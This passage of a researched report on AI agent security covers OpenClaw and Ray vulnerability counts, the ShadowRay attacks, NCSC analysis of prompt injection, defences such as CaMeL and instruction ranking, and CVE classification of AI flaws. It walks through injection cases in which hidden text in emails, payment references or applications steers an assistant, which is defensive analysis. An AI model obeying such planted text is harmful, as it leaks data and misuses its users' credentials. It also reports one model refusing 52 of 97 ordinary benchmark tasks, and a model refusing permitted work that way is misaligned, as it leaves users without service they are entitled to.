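Published counts of OpenClaw's problems range from two dozen to half a million because they measure different things. The counts come from Admin By Request; AISLE, a company that finds and reports software flaws; *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents; and ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own account of a review by the security firm Trail of Bits.

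| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 42,000 | Installations that researchers found exposed on the internet | AISLE |
| About 500,000 | Installations reported as facing the internet | *ASTELD* |
| More than 30,000 | Installations with serious observed risks | *ASTELD* |
| More than 15,000 | Installations open to attack through known flaws | *ASTELD* |
| 512, eight of them critical | Flaws from a broad audit around the time of the January fix | Admin By Request |
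| More than 100 | Security advisories in public trackers during the first five months | *ASTELD* |
| 24, none of them critical | Flaws that the Trail of Bits review confirmed | ClawBeat |

*ASTELD* reports that only about 3% of internet-facing installations were open to attack through a known flaw. The rest may have required a login, run a newer version or had a flaw nobody had found yet. None of these figures measures how many installations were actually broken into.

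The drop from 512 flaws to 24 also doesn't measure progress. Trail of Bits used AI tools to look for problems, and the 24 are those that remained after people reviewed the results. An audit that reports every possible weakness will produce a much longer list from the same code. The severity ratings are more encouraging, with two flaws rated high, 16 medium and six low. The project released fixes for all the actionable flaws in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

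Other repairs were partial. AISLE reports that in January 2026 OpenClaw stopped accepting everyone by default and began requiring pairing, in which the owner approves a new contact. Version 2.0, released on 31 August, added a sandbox for untrusted code and a protected store for passwords. But ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that the sandbox is off by default and the stored passwords are not encrypted.

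### Ray's missing login

Ray lets a team scale a job from one machine to thousands, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025). Developers use it to train models and run them for customers. Users submit jobs through a web dashboard to a cluster, which is a group of machines working together. In 2023 the dashboard had no login, so anyone who could reach it over a network could run any program on the cluster.

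In late 2023, several groups of researchers, including Bishop Fox (2023), reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four of them. It disputed the fifth, Ray's lack of a login, which was assigned CVE-2023-48022 and a severity score of 9.8.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (30 November 2023) argues that Ray's missing login was neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so a person with access to the dashboard gains nothing by attacking it. Anyscale places the security boundary outside the cluster and expects users to keep untrusted machines from reaching the cluster. It also feared that a login would give users "the facade of security" and make them careless about their networks, but it promised to add one in a future release as an extra layer of defence.

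The argument is sound for a cluster on a closed network, but many clusters were not on one. Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running software, found that official set-up guides encouraged users to let the dashboard accept connections from any network. Many AI specialists didn't know that the dashboard could run jobs. A login, which Anyscale's own hosted clusters already had, would have stopped a stranger who found the dashboard, though it would not have made Ray safe for untrusted users.

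### Two campaigns against exposed clusters

Oligo reported the first campaign, which it named ShadowRay, on 26 March 2024. The earliest sign of a break-in dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the CVE record appeared. MITRE's ATT&CK entry *ShadowRay* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected. Attackers mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo also found exposed database passwords, along with access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe, and saw evidence that the attackers had copied password files.

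The scale is uncertain. Oligo refers to both thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, and both could be true because a cluster contains many machines. But Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), from the same week, reports only 315 affected hosts worldwide. Oligo also estimated that the machines and computing power attackers might have taken were worth almost $1 billion, a figure that does not measure the victims' losses. That sum would rent about 1,165 machines for a year at the highest cloud price Oligo quotes, $858,480 per machine.

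Even the lowest of these counts describes systems in real use, so ShadowRay is much stronger evidence than the OpenClaw demonstrations. OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) classifies the campaign as an AI incident because of the confirmed harm, despite Anyscale's objection. Anyscale described the affected clusters as "misconfigured" and responded by releasing a tool that checks a cluster for open ports, though it acknowledged that the tool could miss some on certain networks.

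In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported a new campaign in which different attackers exploited the same missing login. The campaign may have begun in September 2024. The attackers again mined cryptocurrency, and their software spread automatically between exposed clusters. They distributed it through the code-hosting site GitLab until GitLab removed their account on 5 November, and had moved to GitHub by 10 November. GitHub removed their files on 17 November, but this delayed them by less than a day.

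Lumelsky and Elbaz, who work for Oligo, also used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. Some were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that some of the others were compromised but don't say how many. It is also unclear how much the number of exposed servers has grown. They write that it was a few thousand in the first investigation, but a caption in the same article describes a tenfold increase, which would mean it started above 20,000.

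Three days after that report, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced the login that Anyscale had promised two years earlier. Ray 2.52.0 included it from 26 November, but it was off by default. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, listed that default as a separate flaw, with a score of 9.3. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still marked the original flaw as disputed in October 2026, and many security scanners skip disputed records.

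Version 2.52.0 also fixed CVE-2025-62593, which let a malicious web page or advertisement run commands on the computer of a developer who was using Ray locally, as Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*. On 17 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw and gave federal agencies three days to patch it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Like attacks on OpenClaw's CVE-2026-25253, these attacks go through the victim's own browser, so accepting connections only from the same computer is not enough to protect either product.

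According to Ray's current documentation, Ray requires a login by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61. Users can turn it off.

### Familiar flaws and new consequences

MITRE concludes that systems like OpenClaw introduce "entirely new exploit execution paths". This is partly true, but each kind of problem has a long history in other software.

| Problem | What is familiar | What an agent adds |
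|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Unchecked addresses and inserted commands | The intruder gets a program that is already connected to the user's accounts |
| Exposed installations | A missing login on a public page | The intruder can give orders in plain English |
| Malicious add-ons | Harmful packages in a public directory | The harmful part can be ordinary prose, which a malware scanner may not recognise |
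| Prompt injection | Outside data that a program treats as commands | The agent has to read outside text to do its job |

Most of the confirmed harm comes from familiar kinds of attack. Attackers in the Ray campaigns needed only a missing login, and hiding malware in downloads was common long before AI agents existed. Ray and OpenClaw spread faster than their developers added basic protections, and many people who installed them were not security specialists.

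Prompt injection is different because a login doesn't help against it. At the engineering firm, the assistant has already logged in to the mail server when it reads the supplier's email. If it mistakes a sentence in that email for an order, it can act at once with the firm's credentials. This can happen even if the sentence was innocent. According to MITRE, OpenClaw required no approval in February 2026 for deleting files, using credentials or sending data outside.

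*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) gives some idea of how often an agent carries out harmful actions. Of 205 attacks on QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw, 113 (about 55%) succeeded. The success rate was 85.7% for attempts to collect passwords and keys and 80% for attempts to send data out. The overall rate depends on the mix of attacks. All 14 reconnaissance attempts succeeded, for example, so a test with more of them would have produced a higher figure. The rates for credentials and outgoing data are more useful because those are the actions a firm most needs to restrict.

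### Least privilege and isolation

MITRE's recommended defences for OpenClaw rely heavily on two old principles, least privilege and isolation. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its job requires. Isolation means running a program in a separate environment so that a failure there can't spread. The defences include limits on what each tool may do, separation between the agent's components, and human approval for risky actions.

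At the engineering firm, least privilege could mean letting the assistant read contracts but not change them, and send email only to employees. The firm could also split the work between two agents. One would read outside email and have no tools, and the other would send messages but never receive the outside text directly. An attacker might still cause a false summary with a malicious email, but would find it much harder to get a contract sent to a stranger. This setup would be less convenient, because employees would have to send messages to suppliers themselves or approve each one.

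According to OpenClaw Hub's *CVE-2026-25253 Explained*, Microsoft advised people in February 2026 to run OpenClaw in a dedicated virtual machine or container, not on their normal work computers. A virtual machine is a simulated computer inside a real one. It protects the files on the employee's laptop, but it does not protect the mailbox if the firm has stored the mail password there. So least privilege also has to cover the accounts that the agent can reach from inside the virtual machine.

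Ray needs isolation for a different reason. Its documentation warns that Ray "faithfully executes code" and does not distinguish between a tuning experiment and an intruder's software. Ray also doesn't enforce isolation between jobs in the same cluster. A firm that uses Ray for both customer data and untested code should therefore keep them on separate clusters, even with the login turned on.

These safeguards are also software and can fail. CVE-2026-24763 was a flaw in the sandbox itself, and the one-click attack could switch off OpenClaw's requests for confirmation. A firm should keep such settings where the agent can't change them. Trail of Bits also found that some permissions did not carry over correctly when one request set off several steps. It stressed that revoking access has to affect tasks already under way. If an employee loses access to a contract at noon, an agent that checked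 the employee's permissions only at nine could keep reading it all afternoon.

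## Why the remedy for SQL injection does not fix prompt injection

Least privilege and isolation carry over to AI agents with little change, but the remedy for SQL injection does not. Prompt injection got its name in 2022 from SQL injection, an attack on databases that web developers now know how to prevent. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against taking the comparison further. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that many security specialists misunderstand prompt injection because they assume the two attacks are alike, and that prompt injection may never have a comparable cure.

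### How a database separates commands from data

SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. Suppose the engineering firm has a web page where employees look up colleagues' phone numbers. The page builds each query by pasting the surname that someone types between two quotation marks:

`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

This works until someone types O'Brien. The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the surname and reads "Brien" as the next part of the command. "Brien" means nothing in SQL, so the employee gets an error message. But someone who typed valid SQL after the apostrophe might have been able to read or change the whole database.

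A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the surname separately. The command has a placeholder where the surname belongs:

`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command before it handles the surname, so it can only treat whatever an employee types as a value to compare with the entries in the table. The developer doesn't have to guess what an attacker might type or recognise an attack when it arrives.

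### One sequence of tokens

A language model has no equivalent of that placeholder. The whole context window reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. From this sequence the model calculates a probability for every possible next token:

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

The firm's instructions and the supplier's email both enter this calculation as earlier tokens, and both shift the result. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". A prompt injection succeeds when the attacker's text shifts the probabilities far enough that the model outputs, for example, a request to the mail tool. Many products put labels between the parts of the context window, but the labels are tokens too, so they make the model more likely to treat a passage as data without forcing it to.

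The tasks people give models make it even harder to separate instructions from data. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. The model has to interpret the application to score it, so the hidden line can affect its answer. A database, by contrast, can compare surnames without interpreting them.

### The confused deputy

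David C suggests comparing prompt injection to a different old problem, the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a privileged program into using its authority on their behalf. For example, a firm's backup program may be able to read every folder. If an employee without access to the salary file asks the program to copy that file to a shared folder, and the program checks only its own permissions, it will make the copy. The developer can fix this by making the program check the employee's permissions instead.

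That fix is much harder to apply to a language model. An earlier NCSC article, *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (David C, 2023), describes a bank's assistant that can answer questions and move money. A customer asks whether they are spending more this month. The assistant reads the customer's transactions, including one from an attacker who has hidden instructions in the payment reference, and sends the attacker money. Checking the customer's permissions would not stop the transfer, because customers may move their own money. The bank would need to know whose text prompted the transfer, and the model's output doesn't reliably show that. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

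### What the NCSC advises

Since the NCSC doesn't expect a cure, its advice focuses on limiting what a misled model can do. David C, who links the advice to ETSI's European standard for AI security, recommends deterministic safeguards, which are rules in ordinary code that hold whatever the model outputs. For example, a mail tool could reject every address outside the firm. A second model that looks for suspicious emails doesn't qualify, because an attacker may be able to mislead it too.

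David C also endorses a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The supplier can't read the firm's internal files or send email as an employee, so the assistant couldn't either after opening the supplier's email. This rule would probably have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also prevent the assistant from comparing the supplier's email with the firm's meeting minutes.

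Monitoring can help because attackers usually need several attempts before an injection works. David C suggests recording the model's input, output and tool calls, and investigating failed calls. If the mail tool rejects three unfamiliar addresses in one morning, someone may be refining an attack. The log would also contain text from every contract the assistant had read, so the firm would have to protect the log as carefully as the contracts.

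David C is sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly, and of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. The NCSC gave similar advice for agents in August 2026, calling for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

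### Training models to rank instructions

Many researchers are still trying to make models harder to confuse. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains models to rank instructions by source. The model provider's instructions come first, followed by the application developer's, the user's and finally any text that a tool returns. The model should work down this list, keeping only the answers that also satisfy each new instruction. If none of the remaining answers would satisfy an instruction, the model should ignore that instruction.

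Suppose the firm's developer has told the assistant to email only employees, and the supplier's email asks for a copy of a contract. The assistant cannot satisfy both, so it should ignore the supplier's request. But if the developer never wrote that rule, the request may not conflict with any higher-priority instruction, and the formula alone would allow it.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts. During training, another model kept writing low-ranked messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the ranking, and a short program checked each answer. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The failure rate against these people fell by about two-thirds, but was still nearly 12%. The training also made ordinary chat slightly worse, with the model's win rate against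 an older OpenAI model falling from 71% to 66%.

Leading models still sometimes follow planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 949 attack cases. Attacks succeeded in 1.5% of cases against Claude Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5, compared with 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. The paper cautions that the zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark and does not show that GPT-5.5 is immune.

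A low attack success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 39% after 100 attempts and 92% after 500. Real attempts aren't independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is why Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security. If parameterised queries failed one time in a hundred, attackers would quickly find an input that worked.

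### Marking untrusted text

David C accepts that labelling outside text, for example with tags around an email, makes attacks harder. But Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences in *AutoDojo* and counted spotlighting, a marking method, among the less effective. Researchers have also defeated many published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

*ASIDE* (2025) marks data inside the model. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed amount and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged. In two dimensions, a quarter turn would change (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8). The same word therefore has a different embedding as data than as an instruction, and an attacker can't change its role by rewording the text.

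ASIDE seriously challenges the word "inherently", because it shows that a model can predict the next token and still represent instructions and data differently. However, the model learns from training how to respond to the rotated numbers, so the rotation helps it distinguish instructions from data but does not guarantee that it will act on the distinction. Florian Tramèr, one of CaMeL's creators, says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have improved at telling instructions from data but are still "very, very far from being reliable".

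### Planning before reading

Other defences restrict what outside text can affect, though the model can still mistake that text for instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

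| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The choice of action, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside text | The content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
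| Dual model | A planner with tools refers to outside text by a label, while a second model without tools reads it | The values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, which then runs on the outside text | The data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The platform removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action that the model chose before the removal |

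All six designs rule out some useful tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, which agrees with the NCSC's view.

CaMeL, which researchers from Google and ETH Zurich published in March 2025, follows the code-then-execute design. If an employee asked the firm's assistant to send the project lead a summary of the late-delivery terms, CaMeL would handle the request in three steps.

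1. A planning model reads the request but no documents. It writes a program that finds the relevant files, has them summarised and emails the summary to the project lead.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs a summary, a second model with no tools reads the files and writes one.
3. The interpreter keeps track of which values came from which source, and checks each tool call against the firm's policies.

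The supplier's email can distort the summary, but it can't add a step that sends a contract to someone else, because the planner finished the program before any model read the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity. Outside data may determine which planned branch the program takes but can't create a new one. With a parameterised query, the software similarly fixes the command before adding the data. The old remedy can therefore protect the system around a model, though developers can't apply it inside the model.

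Setting the program's steps in advance is not always enough. In Willison's example, a user asks the system to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can alter the notes could replace the address, and the planned step would then send the document to the wrong person. CaMeL's interpreter tracks where the address came from, so a policy can require the user's approval before the document is sent. But someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who see too many approval requests may start accepting all of them.

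### Gaps in CaMeL's guarantee

CaMeL does not guarantee that a summary is true. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes another limit, "branch steering", in which misleading content on a screen sends an agent down a branch that the plan allows but the user wouldn't want.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a gap in how CaMeL tracks data. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email asks for a quick reply. If the value stays at "no", it reveals that the email didn't ask for one, but CaMeL still treats the value as trusted. One such leak reveals little, though repeated runs could reveal more.

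The guarantee can also fail when one agent delegates work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the notification agent. The summary contained text planted in the applicant database. The notification agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted instruction, so the data also went to an outside address. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents in separate fields, again following the idea behind parameterised queries.

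### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped create CaMeL, also measured how many ordinary tasks agents completed when not under attack. In the "with CaMeL" columns, every agent in the system had its own CaMeL protection.

| Model | Email, banking and travel tasks, without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Industrial equipment tasks, without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
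| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 64.3% | 20.5% |

On the email, banking and travel benchmark, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to lose less from these restrictions. The first pair of columns mostly supports this, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 lost 13 to 16 points while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 34 to 40. The results on the industrial tasks are less clear, because Fable 5 lost more than GPT-4.1. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 email, banking and travel tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the other 45, it lost about seven points.

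For GPT-5.5, CaMeL had a downside but no measured security benefit, because none of the benchmark's attacks worked without it either. Any protection a firm gains by using CaMeL with this model is against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

Other tests found larger losses in performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports results for an adapted version of CaMeL on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own design. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and their version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

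Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Two less restrictive designs, Progent and ROPE, reduced it by at most seven points in their main tests. Progent limits an agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, and ROPE checks where sensitive values came from. The comparison may favour ROPE because some of the same researchers created it.

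Most of CaMeL's failures in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues occurred because it separates planning from data, so the planner had to choose a plan before seeing any data. Requests such as "do everything on my to-do list" can hardly be planned this way. Ma and colleagues found that such requests were also the easiest to attack. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more precise kinds of request.

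### Mechanism and forecast

The NCSC's central claim, that current models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data, follows from how the models work. Training and marking only change probabilities, so they can't provide a guarantee. NIST cites a theoretical result that supports this conclusion, which is that for any behaviour a model has a chance of showing, there is a prompt that can trigger it.

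The claim that this will never change is a forecast. In 2023 David C wrote that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue" with the technology. The 2025 article says in one place that the risk "can't be mitigated", but elsewhere says only that there is "a good chance" it will never be properly fixed. The evidence supports the more cautious wording, since future models could build on ideas like ASIDE's.

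The prediction of widespread harm is more speculative because it depends on what developers and attackers do. David C warns that a wave of breaches similar to the one from SQL injection may follow. CIR Magazine's *Firms warned over AI vulnerability misunderstanding* reports a stronger warning that the breaches could exceed those of the 2010s. Confirmed cases are still scarce, and MITRE had not graded indirect prompt injection as "realized" by July 2026. But SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after specialists first described them, so the scarcity of cases so far is weak evidence against the prediction. However, developers of agents already have designs that limit the damage, and could make them standard before attacks become common.

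Refuting the NCSC would require a model that reads instructions and outside text together, does ordinary work about as well as current models, and comes with a proof that outside text can't make it take an action the user hasn't authorised. A perfect benchmark score would not be enough, because even with no successful attacks in 949 cases, the 95% confidence interval that Peters-Gill and colleagues calculated allows a true success rate of up to 0.4%. CaMeL doesn't refute the NCSC either, because its second model is still confusable, and David C recommends this kind of design. The NCSC's forecast of breaches can be tested separately. It would have overestimated the danger if firms used agents widely for several years, kept records of their context windows and traced few breaches to prompt injection.

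## Identifying and scoring AI vulnerabilities with CVE, CWE and CVSS

Tracing breaches to prompt injection or any other weakness requires agreed names for the flaws behind them. For ordinary software, security teams rely on three systems. The CVE list gives each vulnerability an identifier, the CWE list sorts vulnerabilities by type of weakness, and CVSS rates their severity from 0 to 10. All three work fairly well for flaws in the software around a language model, but specialists disagree about whether they should cover the model itself.

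### From report to patch

GitLab, which makes a platform for software projects, handled one prompt injection flaw in the normal way. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces the record, which shows five steps.

1. A researcher reported through GitLab's bug bounty programme that an attacker could use prompt injection to read a private issue (a project's internal discussion of a task or bug).
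2. GitLab reserved the identifier CVE-2024-3303 in April 2024. It could do this because it is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that may assign identifiers itself.
3. It filed the flaw under CWE-1427, the weakness type for prompt injection.
4. It gave the flaw a severity score of 6.4, which counts as medium.
5. In February 2025 it published the record and told customers to upgrade to one of three corrected versions.

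This sequence assumes a named product, a flaw others can reproduce, and a fix. GitLab's customers could compare their version number with the record to see whether they had to upgrade.

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, fits less well. Its record in GCVE (2025) has a dash in place of the affected version, because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and customers had nothing to upgrade. The page also shows the Exploit Prediction Scoring System's estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026 that estimate was about 7%, higher than for 94% of vulnerabilities, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw for everyone eighteen months earlier.

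A flaw that lies only in the model also fits the other two assumptions poorly. Suppose a jailbreak works in 3 of every 100 attempts. A second tester might try it 20 times and never reproduce it. If further training cut the rate to 1 in 100, the developer still could not honestly mark the flaw as fixed.

### The dispute over identifiers for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for any suggested model CVE. The model must have failed at inference, the process of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that breaks a security property. The problem must also be specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks suggested model CVEs almost never pass either test.

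NVIDIA argues that model extraction succeeds because a service allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail, such as the model's raw scores for each possible next word. The model is working as intended, so NVIDIA places the fault in the access controls. It applies the same reasoning to membership inference and data extraction, which leak training data through a model's normal output, and says developers should respond with measures such as differential privacy or query monitoring. NVIDIA compares these two attacks to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time through a vulnerable web application, and the CVE belongs to the application because the database works as designed.

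The database comparison works better for extraction than for leaked training data. A database is supposed to hold its records, and an application can check who may read each one. But a model that outputs a patient's record should not have memorised it, and an application cannot set permissions on individual facts stored in the weights. Developers also usually apply differential privacy during training, so this remedy changes the model rather than the application. If the publisher trains a corrected version, everyone who downloaded the old weights needs to know which files to replace. An identifier would help them, so such a case seems to pass NVIDIA's second test.

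NVIDIA allows one exception, for weights that someone has deliberately backdoored by poisoning the training data. A file of such weights is a distinct object that users can track, though NVIDIA thinks checking where models come from will often work better.

Other security companies worry more about flaws that have no identifier. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* argues that without one, a flaw takes longer to fix after it is discovered. In January 2026, Palo Alto Networks proposed a separate centre for sharing information about AI threats. Rootshell's *Modernizing Vulnerability Sharing for AI Threats* (2026), which describes the proposal, argues that the CVE system was never designed for poisoning, evasion or backdoors. This partly supports NVIDIA, since it also implies that CVE is the wrong place to record such flaws, but NVIDIA's approach leaves many of them with no place to be recorded.

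A narrower rule might satisfy both sides. A model flaw could get a CVE identifier if a named version has it, other people can measure it, and a replacement version lacks it. That would cover a backdoored file or a model that recites a particular password. It would exclude the general fact that users can jailbreak language models, which is already well known.

### The unpublished playbook and OpenAI's policy

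The CVE Program has been working on official guidance since August 2024, when, according to Zafran, it formed an AI Working Group. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) show that the group was drafting a document in January 2025. In October the group presented the Board with a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The draft concentrates on prompt injection and on model files that run code when loaded. The group thinks, much as NVIDIA does, that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

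In October the Board had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and there is no clear sign that it has appeared since. More than 700 people registered for a forum on AI that the CVE Program (2026) held in July 2026, but participants mostly discussed using AI to find flaws in ordinary software. They pointed to gaps in how the programme assigns identifiers and did not agree on broader changes.

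Vendors therefore have a good deal of freedom in deciding which flaws get a CVE. OpenAI's policy as a numbering authority, published on 20 November 2025, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour, which it treats as safety issues and directs to other reporting channels (OpenAI, 2025). It also excludes misconfigurations and fixes that only add another layer of defence. Most importantly for CVE counts, OpenAI will generally not reserve an identifier for a flaw on its own servers. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE and tagged it as affecting only a hosted service, but under OpenAI's policy it would probably not have received one.

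OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this, since customers can't patch its servers. But they may still want to know that a flaw existed, for example to decide whether to check old logs for a leak.

People also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. The CVE Board has discussed a case in which one numbering authority did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability and another published the record. CVE Program guidance on using AI to assess flaws advises against assigning an identifier if the only exposed installations are unsupported or have little relevance to real-world security. Taken literally, that rule might have left Ray's missing login without a CVE because Anyscale did not support clusters on open networks, even though attackers were breaking into those clusters.

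### CWE-1426 and CWE-1427

Two of the CWE types written for generative AI cover a model's input and output. CWE-1427 applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's instructions. CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", applies when a product uses a model's output without checking it properly. Both types fit if an outsider's email makes the engineering firm's assistant send away a contract, because the platform put the email into the context window and the mail tool accepted an address that nobody had checked.

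CWE-1427 describes the weakness as a fault in how the product constructs its prompts, which suggests that constructing them better would fix it. If the NCSC is right that no known way of constructing prompts fixes it reliably, a vendor can fix one vulnerability of this type while the weakness remains in the product.

Five of the vulnerabilities that vendors and researchers have filed under CWE-1427 show how the type works in practice.

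| Product | Identifier | What an injection could do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | CVE-2024-3303 | Reveal a private issue | 6.4 |
| Salesforce Mulesoft Anypoint Code Builder | CVE-2025-10875 | Inject code | 6.5 |
| Salesforce Mulesoft Anypoint Code Builder | CVE-2025-64318 | Change configuration files | 5.3 |
| Salesforce Agentforce Vibes Extension | CVE-2025-64320 | Inject code | 6.5 |
| Windsurf, a coding tool | CVE-2025-36730 | Make the tool follow instructions in a file name | 4.6 (CVSS 4.0) |

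All five are medium, but the ratings behind them are not always consistent. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave CVE-2025-10875 its score of 6.5, judging the damage to confidentiality and integrity to be low. In the same record, it rated the technical impact as "total" under another system, SSVC.

EchoLeak is not on this list because Microsoft filed it under CWE-74, the general type for injection. An older copy of the record, from August 2025, has CWE-77, command injection. The more specific type for prompt injection, CWE-1427, was already available, and GitLab had used it publicly four months before Microsoft's record appeared. A search for CWE-1427 will therefore miss the best-known example of prompt injection.

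### About 2,000 AI records among 128,000

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried to count AI flaws by reading the records instead of relying on their labels. He ran about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 through a system of language-model agents, in which one agent proposes a classification and another criticises it. The system sorted each record into one of three groups, then matched the adversarial records to NIST's taxonomy.

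| Group | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain: traditional flaws in software that AI systems use | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI: attacks on the AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |

Two-thirds of the AI-related records therefore describe traditional flaws. Maugeri also found that adversarial records became more common from 2024 and that some of NIST's attack classes were under-represented.

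The percentages may be inaccurate because AI records are rare. If the agents wrongly labelled one in 200 unrelated records as AI-related, that would add about 630 false cases, nearly a third of the reported total. The records also contain little information for a classifier to use. EchoLeak's description is one sentence that mentions "Ai command injection" and a disclosure of information, but not the email that carried the attack. Maugeri recommends writing more detailed records and using full advisories.

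Under NVIDIA's tests, almost no case of model extraction or membership inference would get a CVE, however often these attacks happened. Limited coverage of some attack classes therefore does not show that those attacks are rare.

### Two scores for EchoLeak

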